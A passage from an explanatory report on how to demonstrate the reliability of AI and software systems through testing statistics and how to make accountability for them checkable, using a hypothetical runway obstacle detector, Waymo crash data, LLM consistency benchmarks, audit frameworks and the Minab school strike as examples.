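A detector whose error rate is half the limit will probably fail any one of the three versions of the test, so developers who want to pass need an error rate far below the limit. At ten landings a day, the shortest version takes 300 days and the longest about 630.

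Testers have to choose the number of landings and the number of misses allowed before they start. Suppose they plan 2,995 landings with no misses allowed, see one miss, and decide to continue to 4,740. A detector that misses 1 in 1,000 can now pass either by having no misses in the first 2,995 landings or by having one there and none in the rest. This raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

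### What 95% confidence means

If the detector's true failure rate were above its limit, the chance of seeing no failures in 2,995 landings would be at most 5%. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that the 95% confidence figure describes the test. It does not mean that a detector with no failures in those landings has a 95% chance of meeting its limit.

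The difference matters when most candidates are bad. Suppose suppliers submit 1,000 detectors, of which 100 miss 1 obstacle in 10,000 and 900 miss slightly more than 1 in 1,000. About 74 of the good detectors and about 45 of the bad ones would pass. More than a third of the detectors that passed a test at 95% confidence would therefore exceed the limit.

To say how probable it is that a particular detector meets its limit, an assessor needs an estimate of how likely that was before the test. Bayesian methods combine such an estimate, called a prior, with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what an observer with no prior information should conclude from t<sub>0</sub> hours without failure. The chance of surviving another t hours is:

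t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another ten is 99%, but the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%.

### Failure rates too low to test

Airliners have to meet a much stricter limit. Failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should not be expected even once in the combined life of all aircraft of a type, which Bloomfield and Rushby translate into about one per billion hours. Under the zero-failure rule, testers would need about three billion failure-free hours, which would take one aircraft 342,000 years of nonstop flying, or a thousand aircraft 342 years. The limit is not unreasonably strict, because Littlewood and Strigini note that it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

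In a second paper from 1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined possible shortcuts. They first considered reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed the first bug and on 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

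Testing finds the most frequent faults first, so reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time grew almost twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

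Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. Their flight-control example handles ten inputs a second, so testers have to check a very large number of inputs to cover one flight. If a system acted only once a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the same level of reliability would take 16 days to test. The runway detector also acts rarely, once per landing, but its tests need a real object on a real runway, so a faster computer wouldn't shorten them.

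In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that it is possible to attach a probability to software failure in at least one meaningful case, although some engineers conclude that nobody should try. Ashmore accepts that this is unlikely to be practical in every case, but argues that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

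In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the limit on the reliability that can be validated depends on the system and on what evidence people can feasibly collect. They deny that their 1993 work set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, as other writers have claimed. Where a requirement is beyond the limit, they say operators can decline to deploy the system or deploy it while acknowledging that confidence in it is limited. Regulators can also set a weaker requirement, at least at first, which makes the decision a political one about acceptable risk. This seems more honest than keeping a strict requirement that nobody can check.

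### Self-driving miles

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher.

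For years no fleet could cover that distance, but Waymo's robotaxis probably passed 275 million miles in July 2026. The company reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) had put the total at just over 220 million.

The distance alone doesn't satisfy RAND's condition, because the miles also have to be free of fatalities. Waymo's main safety measure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether anyone died. It is strong evidence about serious crashes, though. The company reports 95% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. Chance could plausibly account for 3 crashes if the true average were as high as nine, but not if it were near 58. Detecting a difference in serious crashes takes fewer miles than detecting one in deaths,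 because human drivers in these areas have serious crashes at nearly 20 times the national rate of fatalities.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, supports the same conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* compares about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in four cities. It found that the driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. When the results came out in July 2026, Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called them some of the strongest evidence yet that driverless vehicles can be safer than human drivers.

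Testing cannot yet support claims of a much larger advantage over humans. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a Volkswagen chief executive who thought even a tenfold reduction in deaths was "nowhere near good enough", and they describe a target of 100 or even 1,000 times better as widely accepted. Showing a hundredfold reduction in deaths would take 27.5 billion fatality-free miles, or more than 130 years at Waymo's pace of about 50 million miles a quarter.

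RAND asked how much driving would justify confidence before deployment, but Waymo collected most of its evidence while carrying passengers. The company says it uses a separate safety case to judge readiness for the road, and the crash data confirm that judgement only afterwards.

### Counting earlier evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge without claiming more than they know. The assessor states one belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000", instead of a complete prior. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the lowest confidence after the test.

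For a clean test, Zhao and colleagues proved that the worst prior puts all the belief at two points. Let ε be the developers' goal, θ the assessor's confidence that the system meets it, and p the limit to be shown. In the worst case, the failure rate is exactly ε with probability θ, and just above p otherwise. After n clean trials, the confidence that the system meets the limit is at least:

θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>]

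Suppose the runway detector's developers aimed for 1 miss in 10,000, ten times better than the limit. The number of clean landings then depends on how confident the assessor was before the test:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean landings for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident can cut the 2,995 landings by more than two-thirds, while a sceptical one needs almost twice the original number. For RAND's problem, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the required 275 million miles would fall to 69 million if the assessor were already 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, and would rise to 476 million if the assessor were only 10% confident.

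A single missed obstacle greatly increases the testing this method requires. The worst prior changes after a miss because the assessor's statement also allows for a nearly perfect detector, which would almost never miss. The miss is then strong evidence against the belief that made the short test possible. An assessor who has 90% prior confidence and assumes that the true miss rate is at least one in a million needs about 7,700 landings with one miss, compared with 4,740 under the ordinary rule.

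The 90% is harder to justify. It could come from a good record on earlier projects. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A 90% chance therefore requires eight successes out of eight. For the runway detector, success means 1 miss in 10,000, and showing that for each earlier detector would take about 30,000 clean landings. The earlier projects would also have to be similar to this one, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity between software projects.

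Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. That works for a car that can brake to a stop when its main software fails, but it helps much less with the runway detector, which has no simple backup that can detect a crate.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers are 95% confident that conventional aircraft software has no dangerous faults, a failure-free test of n hours supports a prediction of about 10n further failure-free hours. Few aircraft fly in the first year of service, so engineers might need confidence for only 100,000 hours, and a test of 10,000 hours would be enough. Each year of failure-free operation then supports confidence in the next. They warn that this reasoning may not apply to AI components, because the prior confidence comes from understanding why the design works.

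### Concentrating on difficult cases

Testers can also learn more from each trial by choosing conditions in which failures are likely. In importance sampling, testers run these conditions more often than they occur in real use, then give each result less weight to avoid distorting the overall estimate. If condition x makes up a share w(x) of real use and a share v(x) of the tests, each failure in it counts as w(x)/v(x) of a failure.

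Suppose low sun on wet concrete accounts for 1% of the landings with an obstacle, and the detector misses 8% of obstacles in those conditions. In 3,000 representative landings, testers would meet the condition about 30 times and see two or three misses. If they devoted half the landings to it, they would expect about 120 misses, each counted as 0.01/0.5, or one-fiftieth, of a miss. The condition's contribution to the overall miss rate would then be 120 × 0.02 / 3,000, or 8 in 10,000. This is the correct figure, and the estimate is far more precise than one based on two or three misses.

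Importance sampling leaves weaker evidence about the other 99% of conditions. They now get only 1,500 landings, and even if the detector gets through all of those without a miss, they show only that its miss rate there is below 1 in 500, while the requirement is 1 in 1,000. The method therefore works well when testers already have good reason to believe the remaining conditions are easy, but it can mislead them badly if the detector has a weakness they haven't thought of.

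A computer can simulate millions of landings, enough to remove almost all the statistical uncertainty. Littlewood and Strigini point out that when cheap computing makes very long tests feasible, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test equipment reproduces real conditions and whether the program that marks each result as right or wrong can be trusted. Running more simulations does not reduce these doubts.

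Engineers can check a simulator by staging some real landings and reproducing each in simulation. A disagreement is dangerous when the simulated detector reports the obstacle but the real one misses it. If 300 pairs of real and simulated landings contain no dangerous disagreements, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that they happen in fewer than 1 landing in 100. That limit is ten times the detector's total allowed failure rate. Showing that they happen in fewer than 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 real landings, as many as the simulator was meant to replace.

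Simulation is still useful for finding weaknesses and for justifying a prior that real landings then test. It saves more real-world testing when one validated simulator serves many versions of a detector, although a new version may depend on image details that did not need to be accurate for earlier versions.

### Redundancy and shared errors

Hardware engineers get high reliability from ordinary parts by duplicating them. A system of three computers that takes a majority vote fails only when at least two of them fail together. If each computer fails independently with probability p, the system fails with a probability of about 3p<sup>2</sup>. Butler and Finelli consider programs that each fail on one input in a million, a rate that a feasible amount of testing could establish. Under the same assumption of independence, voting among three such programs would reduce the failure rate to about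 three in a trillion.

However, the calculation holds only if the programs fail independently, and programs written by different people often fail on the same inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, and their failures coincided far more often than those of independent programs would have. Without independence, the hourly failure probability in Butler and Finelli's example could be anywhere from zero to about 1%, instead of about one in 100 million.

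Systems built by separate teams can still fail together, because some inputs are difficult for all of them. Suppose two runway detectors each miss 1 obstacle in 100. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same obstacle 1 time in 10,000. But suppose both detectors always see the same 90% of obstacles and each misses 10% of the rest, which might be grey objects on grey concrete. Even if their misses on those harder obstacles are independent, both will miss 10% × 10% × 10% of all obstacles, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the rate in the first calculation.

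Using different sensors should help more than using different software, since radar doesn't depend on an object's colour. Testers still have to test the pair to measure how often both fail together. Butler and Finelli give an example in which joint failures happen once in ten million hours. Testers could run that system for 100 years, most likely see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that its parts were independent.

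### Assumptions behind the count

The mathematics behind the figure of 2,995 also assumes that the landings represent real use, that they are independent, and that the system doesn't change. In addition, someone must correctly identify every miss.

Representative landings follow the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of situation occurs. Suppose 2% of the obstacles at the operator's airfields are animals and the detector misses one animal in ten. Animals alone then produce 2 misses in 1,000, twice the limit, but a test that used only crates and tools could record no misses. The combinatorial plans in the previous section are also unrepresentative, because they deliberately include rare combinations as often as common ones. Testers therefore can't add those landings to the 2,995 without weighting them.

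Robotaxi crash rates show how much the profile can matter. In IIHS's comparison, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% above. The pattern also depends on what researchers measure. Waymo's figures for crashes with injuries show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%), after the company adjusted the human rates for where in each city its cars drive most.

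Trials may not be independent when testers repeat them under nearly the same conditions. If one crate stays on the runway for ten landings and the light and the crate's position hardly change, all ten may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where every group of ten shares one outcome, 2,995 landings amount to only 300 separate trials, which support a limit of 1 miss in 100. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculates that assessors need more testing after consecutive failures than after the same number of scattered ones.

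Every software update violates the third assumption. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires reliability tests to use the same version of the software that the claim is about. For the runway detector, an update after 250 days of testing would strictly require restarting the test. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase the failure rate, even though developers expect fixes to improve the software. If the software in Waymo's cars changed during their 271 million miles, the total describes a series of systems rather than a single one. The problem is worse for AI agents, whose models and tools can change without their operators' knowledge.

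Zhao and colleagues tried to allow for change by applying reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's early test data. They checked each model's past forecasts and corrected for its errors, which made the models potentially useful for planning tests. But the data recorded how often human drivers took over from the software, which the researchers warn is a poor measure of safety. A driver who trusts the car more may take over less often, even when they need to.

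Failures are hard to record correctly once a system is in use. If the runway detector misses a crate near the edge and the aircraft lands safely beside it, the log will show a normal landing. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss the opposite problem with a monitor that can make a car brake. A safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

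Missing detail can also make a claim too strong. A log may record that a monitor failed four times in 50,000 decisions without recording whether it raised false alarms or overlooked real dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that filling in the missing details with assumptions meant to be pessimistic can still produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. The runway detector's log should therefore record misses and false reports separately from the start.

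### Repeating the same task

The runway detector always gives the same answer for the same image, so testers learn nothing by showing it an image twice. Large language models usually choose their words partly at random. They may therefore answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, and their average accuracy can hide this inconsistency.

Researchers at Google measured the difference on questions that most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 544 questions in 136 families of four. One asks how many of the mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions in a family have the same logic and differ in details such as names or layout. The researchers ran each question six times on 18 models and calculated the chance that four runs, picked at random from the six, would all be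 correct. If c of the six answers are right, this is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c correct runs. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but only a 33% chance of four correct runs. Multiplying the results for all four questions gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
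|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when every answer had to be right. This stricter measure also widened small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure, although 4.4 of those points came from refusals to answer.

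A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The top models do better because their errors are concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and half from questions it got wrong on only some runs. Running a model several times and taking the most common answer can help with the second kind of error but not with the first.

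A second model is also an imperfect safeguard, because different models can fail on the same questions, just as Knight and Leveson's programs failed on the same inputs. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three questions caused few errors. More computing time for reasoning helped mainly with text and symbols. On Gemini 4 Carbon, it raised the stricter score from 55% to 98% for mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% for vision. About three-quarters of all wrong answers involved misperceiving an image, which is a concern for using such a model to look for obstacles.

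The scores can't serve as estimates of failure rates in use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, instead of sampling from an operational profile. People also made mistakes. Individual volunteers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, even though the researchers had removed those that too many people got wrong. If their errors were independent, a person would answer four such questions in a row correctly only 68% of the time.

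Six runs also provide little information about any one question. If a model answers a question correctly six times out of six, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence only that it fails that question less than 39% of the time. The benchmark can compare models because it combines thousands of runs, but an operator who needs a particular task to work every time has to test that task many more times.

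Kelly and colleagues tested single questions without tools, but repeated runs matter for AI agents too, and testers can easily treat them as more evidence than they are. Suppose an agent always fails on 1 in 200 of its users' tasks and always succeeds on the rest. If testers pick 300 of those tasks at random and run each ten times, there is a 22% chance that they pick none of the failing tasks and all 3,000 runs succeed. Testers who counted those runs as 3,000 independent trials would then report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, when the true rate is five times as high.

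## Making accountability checkable

Even a runway detector that meets its limit of 1 miss in 1,000 will eventually miss an obstacle. The operator is accountable only if named people then establish what happened, explain why they accepted the risk, and put right whatever went wrong.

No test of the model alone can measure accountability. Suppose two cargo operators fly the same aircraft with identical detectors. One stores every image and has a named manager sign for each software update, while the other deletes its images every night and has nobody sign for anything. A test of the detector alone must give both operators the same score, although only the first could explain a collision.

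### Five parts and their checks

An auditor can check five parts of accountability separately. For the runway detector, they might look like this:

| Part | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | One named person answers for each decision, such as approving an update or adding a runway to the list | Ask the staff involved, separately, who owned each of ten recent decisions. They should all give the same name, and so should the owner |
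| Authority and time to act | The owner can stop flights without asking permission, and anyone who has to intervene has time to do it | Hold an unannounced exercise in which the owner must ground the fleet, and time pilots' reactions in a simulator |
| Record | The operator keeps the software versions, training data, images, reports and human actions | Pick past landings at random and run the stored images through the stored software. The reports should match the originals |
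| Route for review | Someone outside the project can demand the records and get them | Have an outsider request the records of one landing, and time the response |
| Consequences | Findings lead to repairs, restrictions, compensation or discipline | Take the last ten findings and count how many led to the promised action on time |

Checking how much time a person has to act can show that they can't do what they are responsible for. Suppose the operator makes the remote pilot responsible for catching any obstacle the detector misses. The aircraft approaches at 50 metres per second and has to start its abort at least 400 metres from the obstacle. On the video link, a pilot can first make out a 30-centimetre crate at 500 metres, which leaves two seconds. If pilots in the simulator need five seconds to notice the crate, decide and press the button, they can't abort in time. The operator then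 has to assign responsibility to someone who could have prevented the accident, such as the manager who approved unattended landings with this detector.

### Planting an incident

The detector's accountability requirement is that staff can fully explain a randomly chosen past landing within one working day. This tests whether the operator keeps ordinary records, but a confident wrong answer could pass because nobody knows the whole truth about the landing. If organisers plant an incident instead, they know the right answer and can mark the staff's explanation against it.

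Suppose the operator has approved version 4.2 of the detector's software. The organisers know from earlier tests that version 4.1 misses grey crates on concrete, so they have a technician install it on one aircraft. They close a runway, place a grey crate near its left edge and send the aircraft in to land. The detector reports a clear runway, and a safety pilot who knows about the crate aborts the landing. The organisers write down what they did and seal the record.

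Thirty days later, an independent team receives only the aircraft's number, the date and the information that there was an obstacle on the runway. The team has one working day and may use only the records. Interviews would make the task easier, but after a real accident some staff may have left, and others may have reasons to remember events favourably.

| Question | Planted answer | What the team finds | Time taken |
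|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The detector missed a crate and the pilot aborted | The images show a crate, every report says "clear", and the log contains the pilot's command | 1 hour |
| Which version ran? | 4.1 | The maintenance sheet says 4.2, but a code that the aircraft recorded at start-up matches 4.1 | 3 hours |
| Did the version matter? | Yes | On the stored images, 4.1 misses the crate and 4.2 reports it | 4 hours |
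| Who accepted the risk of flying 4.1? | Nobody | The operations manager's signed approval covers only 4.2 | 5 hours |
| Who installed 4.1? | A particular technician | Unknown, because all the technicians share one login | Not found |

The operator fails the drill because its technicians share a login, a fault that testing the detector would not have revealed. Once each technician has a separate login, the organisers should plant a different incident, or staff will prepare for the one they have seen. The organisers could delete two minutes of images, in which case the right answer is that the records don't establish what happened. They could also cause a fault in the data link, to catch investigators who blame the AI by default.

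Twenty successes in 20 drills would be much weaker evidence than the detector's 2,995 landings. By the same zero-failure rule, they would give 95% confidence only that investigators succeed at least 86% of the time. Raising that 86% to 99% would take 299 drills without a failure. The drills are useful mainly because each failure identifies a specific gap that the operator can close.

Storing the images needn't be expensive. A one-megapixel greyscale camera that takes 12 images a second produces about 1.4 gigabytes in a two-minute approach. At ten landings a day, that comes to about 1.3 terabytes over 90 days, which fits on one ordinary disk.

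### What records can and cannot show

Investigators can rely on records only if nobody has secretly changed them. A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable by linking each entry to the one before it. For each entry, the software computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one character. If r<sub>n</sub> is the nth record and H is the hash function, the code stored with it is:

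h<sub>n</sub> = H(h<sub>n−1</sub>, r<sub>n</sub>)

Each code depends on the previous one, so anyone who changes an old record has to recompute every later code. The operator could do that, since it controls the log. It therefore needs to send the latest code to an outsider, such as the regulator, perhaps once an hour. If the operator then rewrote earlier records, the recomputed codes would no longer match the one the regulator holds.

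The log can't restore what somebody deleted, and it doesn't protect entries made since the operator last sent out a code. It also preserves false entries. If a technician installs version 4.1 but types "4.2", the hashes will show only that nobody has changed the entry since.

Traceability adds links between records. Investigators should be able to work back from one wrong report to the software version, the images used to train it, the requirement that applied and the person who approved it. The links should also work forwards. If reviewers discover that labellers marked 400 photographs of grey crates as empty runway, the operator needs to know which versions were trained on those photographs and which aircraft carry them.

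Complete records let investigators recompute every number inside a neural network from the input image and the weights, but those millions of numbers don't explain why the network gave a particular answer. To find out, investigators can experiment, for example by erasing a crate's shadow from a stored image and running the detector again. If the output changes from "obstacle" to "clear", the detector relied on the shadow. This explains the answer for one image and suggests what to test next, but it doesn't reveal a general rule.

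Records of human actions are incomplete in a similar way. A log can show that a pilot accepted the detector's report after two seconds, but not whether the pilot looked at the runway or simply trusted the machine, as people often do with automation.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an audit framework from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives two reasons why an AI system can be a "black box" to auditors. The software may be inherently difficult to understand, or the vendor may keep its workings secret. Buyers can deal with secrecy by writing access to the data, models and parameters into the contract, as GAO recommends. They can do little to make a network easier to understand, but people can still answer for their own decisions about it. For example, a manager can explain why the operator flew a detector that nobody had tested on grey objects against grey concrete, even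 if no engineer can explain what the network computed.

### Principles and audits

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, requiring it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that personnel use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. The Defense Innovation Board, which had recommended the principles in 2019, described AI as traceable when technical experts have "an appropriate understanding" of it and when its methods, data sources and documentation can be audited.

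It would be hard to show that a programme had broken either principle, because "appropriate" sets no limit and making all personnel responsible doesn't establish who must answer for a particular decision.

GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives auditors much more guidance. It drew up 31 practices, in four groups covering governance, data, performance and monitoring, after a forum of experts, a literature review and 34 interviews. For each practice, auditors collect and review documents, then interview people to find out whether the documents match what happens.

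Three of the practices closely match parts of accountability:

- **Roles and responsibilities.** Auditors collect organisation charts and policies, assess whether the structure allows timely corrections, and ask staff at all levels whether they understand who has authority over what.
- **Human supervision.** They look at how the work divides between people and the AI system, whether the system gives people accurate information that they can interpret, and whether the agency follows its own procedures.
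- **Traceability.** They examine change logs to see which versions the agency used, what problems it found, what it did about them and how that affected the system's output.

The interviews are probably the most valuable step. The person named on an organisation chart as the runway detector's safety owner may never have heard of the role, and a review of documents alone would miss this. GAO's procedures are weak in that they set no pass marks. Many of the questions begin "to what extent", so two auditors could see the same evidence and reach different verdicts. The procedures for these three practices also don't include reconstructing an incident. An agency could have good change logs and still be unable to explain a particular accident, so it would be useful to add a test in which the agency reconstructs a planted incident.

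A further problem in auditing AI companies is that outsiders often can't see the records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI models. They point out that most outside assessments rely on public information and products, and that when companies allow deeper access, they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The proposed auditors would interview staff and see confidential material, such as model internals, governance records and details of training. They would publish their conclusions but keep that material confidential.

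The auditors would examine the whole company because companies can differ even when their technology is the same, as the two cargo operators with identical detectors do. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which people assess one component and draw conclusions about the whole organisation. A developer's model might pass every test but still be easy to steal, or it might cause harm inside the company without being released.

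The proposal has four assurance levels. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. They recommend that the leading companies move soon to AAL-2, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, so the audits recommended for the near future could still miss it.

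Each finding would come with the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when those conditions changed. An audit of version 4.2 of the runway detector, for example, would lapse when the operator installed version 4.3. To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also want a separate body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

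Consequences are the part of accountability that such audits are least able to supply. An auditor can report that a company ignored its own safety policy, but somebody else has to act on it. Brundage and colleagues look partly to insurers and to governments, which could require audits before buying AI systems. Both could put real pressure on a company that needs insurance or government contracts, but less on one that needs neither.

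### Responsibility gaps and misplaced blame

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly answer for what a learning system does. They argue that people deserve blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had some control over it. Developers don't write a learning system's rules and can't predict its answer to every input, and operators usually understand it even less. Blaming the system makes no sense either, because nobody can meaningfully punish software. That would leave no one to blame for some harms. Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons and concluded that using them would be unethical.

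When an automated system fails, somebody often does get the blame, and it may be the person who had least control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. US crash investigators also found that the software made no allowance for people crossing the road away from a crossing, and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly.

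The problem is older than AI. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) recalls that the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

One reply to the responsibility-gap argument is that people can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing the particular failure. The manager who approves a limit of 1 miss in 1,000 knows that the detector will miss some crates, though not which ones. The manager can therefore answer for whether the limit was reasonable and whether the tests supported it. The reply works less well for a kind of failure that nobody thought of. Investigators then have to ask whether a competent team would have looked for it, as in an ordinary negligence case.

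Another reply is that a society can assign responsibility in advance, whether or not anyone is at fault. The law often makes manufacturers compensate people injured by their defective products, even if they took reasonable care. A regulator could likewise make the cargo operator pay for every collision. Victims would get compensation, and the operator would have a reason to prevent accidents, but this wouldn't settle who deserves blame.

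Assigning responsibility in advance can also create a crumple zone, for instance if the operator writes the remote pilot's name beside every landing. Checking whether the pilot had the authority and time to intervene guards against this. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven go further in their 2018 account of "meaningful human control", which makes it a design requirement that at least one person involved in designing or using a system understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for its effects.

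These replies seem to close most of the gap for the runway detector, because someone can estimate its risk and take formal responsibility for it. They are less convincing for a system whose tasks and surroundings nobody can list in advance.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, though other reports give slightly different figures. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November.

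The fullest public account comes from officials involved in that investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. Torpey (2026) summarises their account in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. The table lists the questions that would be asked in a drill and the public evidence on each.

| Question | Public answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What hit the school? | Two US Tomahawk missiles | Press reports citing US officials; the US government hasn't publicly accepted responsibility |
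| Could anyone have known it was a school? | Yes. Walls separated it from the neighbouring base by 2017, and it had a website and appeared on Google Maps | Commercial satellite images and public web pages |
| Why was it a target? | A US database still listed it as a military site | Unnamed officials |
| What did Maven do? | It recommended the site as a target for the first day | Unnamed officials |
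| Which version ran, and what did it display? | Unknown | No official account |
| Who approved the target, and what had they checked? | Unknown | No official account |

Outsiders can establish what the site was much better than they can establish how the decision was made. They can check the public evidence that it was a school without trusting anyone in the Pentagon, but they would have to trust someone there to accept the claim that staff relied too heavily on AI.

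According to the officials, some users expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that other people are responsible for the data and for finding faults in the intelligence, and denied that any evidence points to a failure of its software. Both accounts could be true, because the software may have worked as designed while users believed it made checks that it didn't. In that case, the failure was that nobody took responsibility for making sure that either a person or the software looked for outdated records.

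Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, which identifies an institution but not a person. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests such a check was technically possible before the strike, but it doesn't show that it would have caught this error or that Palantir had a duty to provide it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

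In another reported failure, an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the people choosing targets never saw the record.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If checking each target against recent images took half an hour, checking 1,000 would take 500 hours, or a little over a week for ten people and about three months for one. Torpey reports that the civilian-harm team at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no such team reviewed the Minab site before the launch. Planners may have had weeks to prepare the list, so the speed of the strikes doesn't by itself prove that nobody had time to check.

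Several outside bodies have tried to review the strike:

- In March, more than 120 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon what part Maven had played. The Pentagon gave no public answer, citing its investigation.
- In June, senators tried to block the defence secretary's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its report, as described in ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).
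- In July, lawmakers again demanded the findings, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.
- In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.
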